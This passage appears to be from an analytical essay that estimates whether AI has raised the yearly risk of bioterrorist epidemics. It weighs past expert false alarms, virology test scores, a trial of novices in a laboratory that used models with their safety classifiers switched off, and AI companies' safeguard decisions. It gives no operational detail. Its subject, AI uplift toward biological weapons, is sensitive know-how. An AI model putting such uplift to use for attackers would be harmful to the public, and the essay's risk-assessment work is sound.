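This last step requires a year for the jump, which the tournament didn't provide. Its forecasts fix the total risk up to 2050 but give little information about its timing. A later jump leaves fewer years before 2050 to account for the same total risk, so it implies a higher rate afterwards. Clancy looked for the highest rate that didn't depend too sharply on the date. If he had chosen 2045 for the experts instead of 2037, the same forecasts would have implied a rate of 1.1%, about twice as high.

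Clancy himself calls the evidence for any jump weak. Most of the changes over time were much smaller than the spread in participants' opinions. The forecasts are consistent with a time of perils, but also with a slow rise or no rise.

The uncertain date hardly affected his own conclusion. When he moved the jump from 15 years away to the following year, the estimated benefit of science fell by only about 5%, even at the experts' rates. But the date is decisive for next year's risk. Taken literally, his model gives no chance that the world changes before 2037. A yearly forecast would have to replace the single date with a probability for each possible date, which means choosing *w* again for every year.

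In another part of his model, Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year of leaving the present regime, mostly because of transformative AI. The chance of still being in it is 82% after ten years and just under 50% after 35. A forecaster could treat the onset of higher biological risk the same way, lowering *w* a little every year instead of waiting for a particular date. The forecaster would need to state a reasonable yearly chance of that change.

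Clancy's assumption that no pandemics occur after a transformation is harder to accept. Extinction does rule out later pandemics, but very fast economic growth, which he uses to identify transformative AI in the forecasts, doesn't obviously do so. People who think AI makes attacks easier would expect some of the highest risks in those years of fast growth. Clancy calls the adjustment conservative because it raises the estimated danger while the present regime lasts. In a forecast of total risk, however, the assumption of no later pandemics would by itself make the danger fall as a transformation becomes more likely.

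Another mixture comes from how Clancy weighs two groups that disagreed, the superforecasters and the experts. He gives about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right, especially about extinction, partly because participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks themselves. If the same weights apply to the two groups' rates after the jump, the average is 0.19% a year. About 70% of that average comes from the experts, who he thinks are probably wrong.

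### When two worlds are too few

AI has developed gradually rather than in a single jump. Companies release new models every few months, and each may help attackers a little more than the last. Suppose that the yearly rate climbs steadily from 0.15% to 1.05% over ten years instead of jumping at the start. Ten quiet years would then lower the probability of "changed" from 20% to only 19.3%, compared with 18.6% for a sudden jump, because the rate would have been low for much of the period. By the end of the decade, the rate would be the same in both cases.

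Several changes may also happen together, and some may offset others. AI advice, laboratory automation and the release of models without safeguards could each raise the rate, while DNA screening or better vaccines could lower it. The formula can include any number of worlds, but each one needs its own rate and probability, and there is hardly any evidence for these numbers even with two worlds.

Adding worlds also tends to raise the forecast, because a rate can't fall below zero but can rise a long way. If *w* is 0.8 and λ1 is 1.05%, the forecast is 0.33%. Moving 10 points of probability from "unchanged" to a safer world with a rate of 0.05% lowers the forecast to 0.32%, while moving them to a world with a rate of 10% raises it to 1.3%. A sceptic could fairly object that anyone can inflate the average by imagining a sufficiently terrible world and giving it a small probability. Quiet years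 provide some evidence against the highest rates, since the odds of a world with a 50% yearly risk halve every 17 months. They provide very little evidence against rates of 1% or 2%, so a forecaster needs other evidence for those rates before giving them any weight.

The safer world deserves more attention than it usually gets. The tournament's experts expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13%, below Clancy's baseline for them, in the second half of the century. Clancy suggests that science could cause such a fall because researchers respond quickly to new threats. Funding for the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases rose sharply during the AIDS epidemic and again when the government feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers were related to COVID-19.

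A deliberate epidemic that provoked a response on that scale would be strong evidence that the world had become more dangerous before the attack, but the response might then push the rate below both λ0 and λ1. The two-world model's figure of 0.72% after one epidemic leaves out any such response. If better defences had already cut the rate from 0.15% to 0.05%, a decade without epidemics would be only 1% more probable than at the old rate, so it could not be used to show that the defences had worked.

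## Do earlier predictions of a break count against this one?

Anyone who uses the two-world model has to choose a starting probability for "changed", and years without a major attack barely move it. One way to choose it is to look at how often similar claims have been right. Several times since 2001, experts have said that new technology or more ambitious terrorists had made a major biological attack much more likely, and no such attack has followed. If claims of a break in the record are usually wrong, the latest one deserves less weight.

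How much less depends on what those experts predicted, and some of them predicted less than their critics remember.

### What 85 experts told Senator Lugar

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Lugar (2005) published the 85 replies in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* and warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. On biology, he asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within five years and within ten.

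| Type of attack | Within 5 years: median (mean) | Within 10 years: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, by terrorists or a government | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

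The ten-year chemical median of 15% is probably a misprint. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) read the individual answers off Lugar's charts and counted only 35 of the 80 below 20%, which puts the median at 20% or higher.

Lugar also put the combined risk of some kind of WMD attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He said nobody could calculate these figures from the separate answers, because the four risks were not independent. Booker and colleagues could not work out where the figures came from.

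They write that none of these attacks has happened since 2005. This is clearly right for nuclear and biological attacks. For chemical attacks, it depends on what "major" means. In 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs and dozens of people died, though apparently more from the explosions than from the gas.

### "More likely than not" by 2013

The boldest forecast came from the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which the US Congress had set up. Its report, *World at Risk* (December 2008), predicted that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency. The commission thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

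The commission's chairman, Bob Graham, said it reached this view after six months of work and interviews with more than 250 officials and experts, according to Government Technology. But according to the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism*, the commission never explained in over 100 pages how it arrived at the probability. The Arms Control Association reported that Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, also criticised the prediction. The commission (2010) nevertheless called the assessment unanimous in its January 2010 report card.

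No nuclear or mass-casualty biological attack took place by the deadline. In April 2013 someone posted letters containing the toxin ricin to President Obama and a senator, but the letters hurt nobody, and it would be odd to call them mass destruction. A very literal reader could still argue that they made the forecast come true, because the commission had not said how many people an attack must kill.

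The commission gave a single probability for two kinds of weapon. Graham Allison's Belfer Center at Harvard also combined them in its *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*, where it assessed the likelihood of a "nuclear or biological attack". If the commission's total was just over 50% and biological weapons accounted for just over half of it, the commission was giving a biological attack about a 25% chance over five years. That is the lowest figure its wording allows, and it is still two and a half times the median answer in Lugar's survey.

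### Rees against Pinker

The astronomer Martin Rees began writing about biological catastrophes in 2002. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that one incident of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. According to Ostertag in *All We Have Is Each Other*, casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment as well as those who died.

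The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), an article the two men wrote together, sets out their reasons. Pinker argued from the record that when an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, "the odds are stacked against it". He added that very few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Rees replied that rare, extreme events account for most of the risk, so a long run of good years can give false confidence.

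COVID-19 then caused well over a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. When the bet fell due in January 2021, both men agreed to wait for better evidence. Matt Ridley reported in the Spectator in December 2024 that they had adopted a rule in 2022. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

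Ridley expected Pinker to win because he thought the agencies would never commit themselves. Pinker also expected to win, although he put the chance of a leak at 60%. In *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, Pinker (2024) accepted that winning would not resolve the scientific question and that the original terms had been too vague.

The result is much clearer for deliberate attacks, since there is no serious case that COVID-19 was one. If Rees was really predicting bioterror, he was wrong. But he says he fervently hoped to lose, and people sometimes make such bets as warnings, so the wager doesn't show how likely he thought an attack was.

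Part of Rees's reasoning may have been right. Ridley quotes him as saying that by 2020 there would be "thousands – even millions" of people able to cause a biological catastrophe. Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 people, which would fit the lower end of that range. If so, Rees was right that many people would have the ability but wrong about what would follow, as Manheim's point about motive would suggest.

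### Warnings without a deadline

Other announcements are harder to score. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook University reported making poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and Wimmer said people would now have to take such possibilities seriously. In February 2016 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, included genome editing in the weapons of mass destruction section of his annual threat assessment. The CRISPR technique had recently made such editing much easier, and Clapper warned that misuse might have far-reaching consequences for national security.

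Neither man gave a date or a probability. There is no known attack using synthetic viruses or edited genomes, but both men warned only of what might happen, so a forecaster can't mark either of them wrong. Their warnings are still relevant to estimating how often experts have thought a new technique changed who could attack.

### How false alarms could lower the weight

Suppose a forecaster gives a new announcement of a break a 20% chance of being right, and holds that estimate about as firmly as if one of five earlier announcements had come true. Learning of five more announcements, all false, makes the record equivalent to one in ten, so the probability that the world has changed falls from 20% to 10%. At the rates used earlier, 0.15% a year in the unchanged world and 1.05% in the changed one, the forecast of an epidemic falls from 0.33% a year to 0.24%.

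That calculation assumes that the five announcements were false, when all the forecaster has seen is that no attack followed. To allow for this, let *q* be the share of announcements that are right. If each was followed by ten quiet years, the forecaster should multiply the probability of each possible value of *q* by

1 − *q*(1 − e^(−10(λ1 − λ0)))

once for every announcement. When λ1 is very high, the expression is close to 1 − *q*, and quiet years are nearly as good as proof that the announcement was false. When λ1 is only a little above λ0, the expression stays close to 1 and the forecaster learns almost nothing.

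| What five earlier announcements claimed, each followed by ten quiet years | Probability that a new one is right |
|---|---|
| No information about earlier announcements | 20% |
| The yearly risk had risen to 1.05% | 19% |
| The yearly risk had risen to 10% | 13% |
| Anything, if the forecaster knows that all five were false | 10% |

So a record of false alarms can halve the weight on "changed", but only if the alarms were specific and extreme enough for quiet years to show they were wrong. The real forecasts fall between the two middle rows. Lugar's median of 20% over ten years is about 2.2% a year, and the lowest reading of the commission's forecast is about 5.6% a year. Both forecasts also concerned attacks much smaller than an epidemic.

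### What a quiet decade can refute

Booker and colleagues judge Lugar's experts more harshly, calling their predictive ability poor partly because so few answered 0% (about one in eighty for a biological attack within ten years). This test is too strict, because someone who gives a 20% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) made a similar error when it said that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to have been valid. The median estimate for a biological attack implied a 90% chance that none would occur.

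A fairer test compares the experts with somebody who disagreed. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance of ten years without a major biological attack. A sceptic who put the risk of an attack at 2% would have said 98%. A decade without an attack was therefore only about 1.2 times as probable on the sceptic's estimate as on the experts'. If both rates had continued for another ten years, to the end of 2024, the ratio for two decades without an attack would still be only 1.5.

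Lugar's combined figure of 70% includes dirty bombs, which the experts considered the most likely kind of attack, so it is a poor guide to whether they were wrong about biological attacks. Using it would make them look much worse, since it left only a 30% chance of a decade without an attack.

Four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year biological question put the risk at 97% or more, and the quiet decade counts heavily against them. Another 11 answered between 50% and 59%. Booker and colleagues suspect that many of these people wrote exactly 50%, perhaps to mean that they had no idea. In the team's reconstruction of the answers for all four types of attack, the type and the time span explained only 8% of the variation. Most of the rest must come from differences between the people answering, so the average is a poor measure of any shared expert view.

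The same researchers also updated the nuclear answers to account for the lack of attacks, which lowered the average ten-year estimate by about a fifth, from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offered this only as an illustration, because they did not trust the survey enough to use it as a prior, but it shows that a decade without an attack lowers a forecast of moderate risk only a little.

### A short list, chosen afterwards

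The five cases are not independent tests. Lugar's ten-year forecasts, the commission's forecast and Rees's prediction all covered the years from 2009 to 2013, so the same quiet years count against all three. Some people also took part in more than one forecast. Graham Allison, for example, answered Lugar's survey and later sat on the commission. If experts talk to one another and read the same intelligence reports, the five cases may amount to only two or three independent tests.

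Hindsight also affects which warnings end up on the list. According to the Cato Institute, hundreds of news reports led with the commission's prediction, which is partly why people remember its failure. The doubts of the experts quoted in ASIS International's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) drew much less attention. The list would also look different if it started a few years earlier. In January 1999, President Clinton told the New York Times that a germ or chemical attack on American soil, or at least the threat of one, was highly likely within a few years. The anthrax letters arrived in 2001. That attack was small and Clinton's prediction was easy to meet, but anyone who considers the ricin letters too minor to fulfill the commission's prediction should also admit that the list's starting date affects how many of its predictions failed.

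These experts also made different claims. Lugar largely took the motive for granted, writing that terrorists would use such weapons if they had the opportunity, and he worried about poorly guarded stocks in the former Soviet Union. Only some of his respondents pointed to new science, including one who wrote that "biological advances will make it too easy for terrorists to create weapons." As Discover's *Bioterror Attack Likely in the Next 5 Years, Congressional Report Says* noted, the commission accepted that terrorist groups still lacked the skill, but it feared that they would find scientists willing to share or sell it.

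The quiet years are better evidence against some of these claims than others. If many terrorists had been looking for a chance to use disease, some would probably have tried harder after 2005, even without much skill. Binder's database shows little sign of that. So the track record provides some support for the intermediate view's low intent rate, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if people's abilities changed.

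### Whether precautions explain the quiet

People who issue warnings usually want someone to act on them, and successful action makes the warning look mistaken. Pinker cites the "Y2K bug", the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, as an example of a false alarm. Programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the lack of widespread failures does not show that the fear was unfounded.

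Governments also took precautions against WMD terrorism. By 2005, an American programme that Lugar had helped to create had worked with Russia to destroy 6,624 nuclear warheads and had given tens of thousands of former weapons scientists peaceful work. Employing the scientists addressed the commission's fear that terrorists would recruit them. But Lugar's respondents already knew about this programme when they made their estimates, so only precautions beyond those they expected could explain why fewer attacks happened than they predicted.

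The commission's forecast was explicitly conditional, so the commission could claim that the world had done enough. But it repeated the warning in January 2010, when it evidently did not think so, and it would therefore have to argue that the decisive action came in the last four years before the deadline. Nobody can rule this out, but a forecaster who credits precautions for every quiet period will never learn anything from quiet periods. If precautions did prevent attacks after 2005, they might also prevent them in the future. That would be a reason to expect a lower rate of attacks in a world changed by AI, though not a reason to doubt that AI has changed it.

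### Why AI may be a different kind of help

The most important objection is that the earlier tools could not tell a beginner why an experiment had failed. Genome databases gave people information, and made-to-order DNA and CRISPR gave them materials and techniques. Language models are starting to help beginners understand their failures, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between receiving a complete answer and searching for its pieces, probably without success.

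If this is right, one of the sceptics' arguments weakens another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that earlier predictions failed because new tools left people without practical guidance. Someone who accepts that explanation should expect different results from a tool that does give practical guidance, and should not count the earlier failures fully against it. Using the discount from the previous section, a forecaster might treat each of the five false alarms as half a case. The probability of "changed" would then fall from 20% to 13%, rather than to the 10% that results from counting each one in full.

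There are also reasons to think the difference matters less. If few people attempted bioterrorism because few wanted to, a lack of guidance was not holding many back. AI's guidance may also be poor. In a trial published in February 2026, chatbots gave novices no significant advantage at laboratory tasks. And supporters of each earlier technology on the list could also point to something new about it, so a claim that AI is different isn't enough to set it apart from them.

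The commission's forecast is the closest precedent, because a scientist who joined a terrorist group would have supplied the same kind of help that AI is now said to give. If anything, a good virologist working in the same lab would be a better guide than a chatbot. The commission thought terrorists could find such people within five years, and there is no sign that they did.

But this failure is better evidence about recruitment than about guidance. A group that approaches a scientist has to trust a stranger, who may refuse to help or call the police. Someone who asks a chatbot needs no accomplice, although the company that runs it may notice and block the request. So the commission may have been right that outside help would be enough but wrong about how easily terrorists could get it, which is what AI affects. Although the 2008 forecast looks like the most embarrassing failure on the list,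 it should therefore count only weakly against the new one.

### The sceptics' record

Political scientist Gregory Koblentz's *Predicting Peril or the Peril of Prediction?* (2011) divides writers on terrorism with unconventional weapons into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists. He discusses how scarce data and common errors of judgement make such a rare danger hard to assess. This difficulty affects both people who expect no attack and people who expect one soon.

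The optimists' predictions have been more accurate so far, but they were easy to get right. Someone who predicted every January from 2005 to 2024 that no terrorist would start an epidemic that year was right all twenty times. The chance of such a run would be 97% at a constant risk of 0.15% a year, and still 81% at seven times that risk.

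## Evidence on capability: how far should it move the weight?

Quiet years and old false alarms move the weight slowly, so forecasters have looked for evidence closer to the supposed cause, namely what people can do in biology with AI that they couldn't do without it. For each result, they need a Bayes factor, which is how much more probable the result is if AI has raised the rate of attacks than if it hasn't. A result that is equally likely either way should leave the probability of "changed" at the earlier 20%, however alarming it sounds.

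### Test scores

The best-known results come from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that SecureBio wrote to measure practical laboratory troubleshooting. Each question includes several statements, and respondents get credit only if they pick out every true one, which helps explain why even specialists score badly.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
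| Expert virologists with the internet only | 22% |
| Novices with AI | 28% |
| Leading models alone (May 2026) | 55–61% |

The scores for models alone come from the Hindustan Times, and the novices' scores come from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The novices' 28% is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, who alternated between answering with AI and without it. Across all eight sets of tasks, some of which went to 47 people with technical training, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

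AI made no clear difference on one set, where the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. People scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Perhaps AI had helped on the other sets mainly by saving people a search, but the result is hard to interpret because the researchers mistakenly left out part of the instructions.

High scores on such a test would not surprise someone who thinks the world is unchanged. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that information was never the main obstacle, and her account is consistent with a model that knows more virology than virologists do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer system, likewise presents the test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack. Suppose a forecaster thinks scores this high had a 95% chance in the changed world and a 70% chance in the unchanged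 one. The Bayes factor is about 1.4, which raises the probability of "changed" from 20% to 25%.

Low scores would have been much more informative. AI that couldn't answer a virologist's questions could hardly open biology to beginners. If poor scores had a 5% chance of appearing in the changed world and a 30% chance in the unchanged one, they would have cut the probability of "changed" from 20% to 4%. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that companies could until recently use such results to help rule out danger. Because that reassurance is already gone, a further rise in scores from 61% to 80% would barely move the weight.

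### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps beginners do the physical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from summer 2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

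The participants worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, so they had to work out what to do and which supplies to use. Three core tasks were proxies for the skills needed to make a virus, and the researchers chose a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

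| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers chose the last row as their main measure before the trial began. Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. With numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can change the result, so "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that would have been easy to detect.

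The result is still stronger evidence against some possibilities than others. The table below compares "AI makes no difference" with three sizes of effect, assuming every success rate for the internet group was equally plausible beforehand.

| Supposed effect of AI on completing the core tasks | How many times more probable the actual result is if AI makes no difference |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times as many people succeed | 1.7 |
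| Twice as many | 4 |
| Three times as many | 15 |

The trial is good evidence against a tripling and hardly any evidence against a 40% improvement. Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than a test planned in advance. But it fits the other signs of a small benefit. People with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

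How far the trial should move *w* depends on what a forecaster means by "changed". Someone who thought that by mid-2025 AI had already tripled the number of beginners able to do such work should lower a 20% probability to less than 2%. The trial is much weaker evidence for someone who expected the change to come from 2026 or 2027 models. If they judge the result 1.5 times as probable in the unchanged world as in the changed one, 20% becomes 14%.

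The trial also resembles the hypothetical one on which Righetti, a senior author of the real one, based his 1.0% a year. In his scenario, AI raised the share of STEM undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. In the real trial, the AI group did 1.4 percentage points worse, with a rough 95% interval from 9 points worse to 6 points better, so the scenario had probably not happened by mid-2025. The virus in the real trial was easier to make than influenza, which strengthens that conclusion, but participants had eight weeks rather than the scenario's three months, which weakens it.

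Righetti told the Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded. Five of them succeeded without AI. If the tasks fairly represent the real work, more untrained people can do that work than many sceptics assume. That would be a reason to raise the estimate of λ0, the risk in the unchanged world, but it has no bearing on whether AI has changed anything.

### Why a model can pass while its user fails

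A test question contains all the information needed to answer it, in the words an expert would use. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it to the model and judge whether the reply makes sense. Novices don't get the full benefit of a model's knowledge even when there is no physical work to do, since Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help.

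The same thing seems to have happened in the trial. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

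Bad advice was also part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting physical work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several options at once and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable combination in their last attempt. Twelve of the 56 finished the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that had made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

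Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had received good advice and succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. This is an upper limit, because the people who spotted the right combination were probably more careful than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect, at least on this task.

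The trial is some evidence against the idea that beginners need a teacher. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that relying on inexperience for protection is risky because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They work with SecureBio, as do some of the people behind the reanalysis, so these aren't independent opinions. But the result for growing cells supports their argument. Judging whether cells are healthy is a standard example of tacit knowledge, and experts had expected beginners to struggle with it. More than half of the internet group learned to do it in eight weeks without a teacher or a chatbot.

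That result weakens Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that practical skill passes mainly from person to person. But if online videos already taught the skill, AI did not remove the barrier, and the record from the YouTube era still applies to people who learn this way.

Neither the test nor the trial covers a whole attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to combine. This makes success look easier than it would be for someone working alone and in secret. But the participants had only 156 hours in the laboratory and four hours of training in how to use AI, and an attacker could spend far longer on both. METR accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what AI does in the real world. Such trials also leave out the trained biologists who worry many experts most. Joe Torres, another of the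 trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI helps experienced laboratory workers more than it helps skilled users of AI.

### What experts thought a high score would mean

As noted earlier, the experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gave a median forecast for 2028 of 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on this test. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

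The experts' forecast is not necessarily 1.5% now, because those who thought the result was years away may have imagined a far more capable AI system achieving it. When the result comes early, they learn about both AI and the test, which may have been easier for a machine than they supposed. They could reasonably conclude from o3's success that passing the test means less than they thought.

There is some evidence that forecasters reacted this way. After o3's result, the Institute put a very similar question about 2028 to 77 other people, including 30 specialists in biosecurity and 17 in virology. Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median of 0.3% in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the same as the earlier experts' baseline. This was a different group, and some may not have heard about the test. Still, if the condition justified 1.5%, the median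 should have risen at least part of the way.

These percentages also aren't directly comparable to Righetti's estimate for terrorists, because "human-caused" outbreaks include accidents and attacks by states. The thresholds differ too, since Parry and colleagues count outbreaks with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, while Righetti counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

The mixture also affects the size of the increase. Suppose that accidents and governments account for half of the 0.3% baseline and that a better chatbot doesn't change the risk from either. To bring the total to 1.5%, the risk from terrorists would have to rise ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%. A forecaster who applies the overall fivefold increase to terrorism alone may therefore understate what the experts believed.

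The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, but 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures removed about nine tenths of the increase. That reduction depends on the safeguards working. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards. But the virology test leaves out openly hazardous material, so even a well-designed safeguard might not have been triggered.

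### From laboratory success to epidemics

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 participants to predict the trial before its results came out.

| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst predictions, though there were only 17 of them. Within a year, experts had greatly underestimated how quickly AI would master the test and greatly overestimated how useful it would be in the laboratory. Both mistakes would be natural for someone who believed that an AI system able to outscore virologists could also guide a beginner.

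Of the 65 participants who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small revision after such a large error about the trial suggests that most of them had never based much of their forecast on what beginners could do with chatbots. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which probably explains some of the agreement in their second answers.

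The forecasters then considered a repeat with newer models in which 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet group. Their median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If risk rose in proportion to laboratory success, five times the original success rate would have raised the forecast to 1.5%, so the actual increase was only a third of the proportional one. When they imagined half of the participants succeeding, ten times the original rate, their forecast rose only to 1.3%.

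There are good reasons for such a discount. A beginner's progress in the laboratory has no effect on the risk from accidents or governments, and little on the risk from people who already have the skill. An attacker also has to obtain materials, avoid the police and want to go through with it. A different calculation, using Righetti's model, gives a similar figure. In that model, people without a doctorate in biology account for about a quarter of today's risk, so if five times as many of them could attack, the total risk would roughly double.

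The discount leaves a small effect when applied to the trial itself. The forecasters' answers roughly fit a rule in which risk grows with the square root of laboratory success, though the rule's estimate is somewhat low for the tenfold case. Under this rule, the estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks adds about 15% to the risk, and the top of its range, 2.35, adds about 50%. Righetti's 0.15% a year would become 0.17% in the first case and 0.23% in the second. Nobody has tested the rule against real attacks, and it is based on the answers of forecasters who had just misjudged the trial.

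### What the companies have concluded

AI companies have sounded more worried than these forecasters. The Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. OpenAI began treating its leading models as "High" in biology, the level it uses for systems that could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. According to Transformer, in December 2025 it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of providing such help.

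Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because people using the model had done better in a planning exercise about acquiring biological weapons. By February 2026, when it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic was basing those protections on what the model had demonstrated in tests. It did not believe the model needed the next level of safeguards, which, as Transformer points out, Anthropic had not yet officially defined.

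These decisions may have been sensible, but they are weak evidence that the rate of attacks has changed. Waiting for proof of danger may mean acting too late, so a company adopts the stricter level as soon as it can't rule the danger out. Once models scored well on tests, companies would have reached that point whether or not the rate had changed. If a forecaster gives the precautions a 95% chance if the rate has changed and an 80% chance if it hasn't, the probability of a change rises only from 20% to 23%. Even that increase is too large for a forecaster who has already counted the test scores, because the companies were largely responding to the same scores. Stricter levels also bring safeguards that make it harder for an attacker to use whatever ability the company has found in its model.

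Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6 that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation "translates into real world uplift". It also acknowledges that it has a limited understanding of who the attackers would be and what they would need.

The detailed results behind the decisions are more useful than the labels. Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better experimental plans with its Mythos and Opus models than with the internet alone, yet every plan contained an error that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas. A forecaster who cares mainly about trained attackers should give these results more weight than the trial of beginners, because the participants had relevant training. But Anthropic tested the plans on paper, and an expert who runs a faulty plan can find the error and try again.

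Newer AI systems can also operate other software. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could take the first steps in using specialised biological programs, which until now have needed some expertise. This could reduce the skill an attacker needs. But this too is a result from work on a computer, and the Active Site trial gives reason not to assume that such results carry over to the laboratory.

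### The results that would count most

The strongest support for the view that the record is out of date would come from repeating the trial and finding that current models raised beginners' success rate on a single start-to-finish task from 5% to 25% or more. Few forecasters expect this. After seeing the 2025 results, participants in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A result of 25% would show that AI was removing an obstacle that had stopped most beginners, and sceptics could no longer argue that models' high test scores don't carry over to practical work.

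The best result for people who anchor on the historical record would be a much larger trial in which practised users of current models did no better than people with the internet. Active Site's 2025 trial was too small to show this. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. METR estimates that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money.

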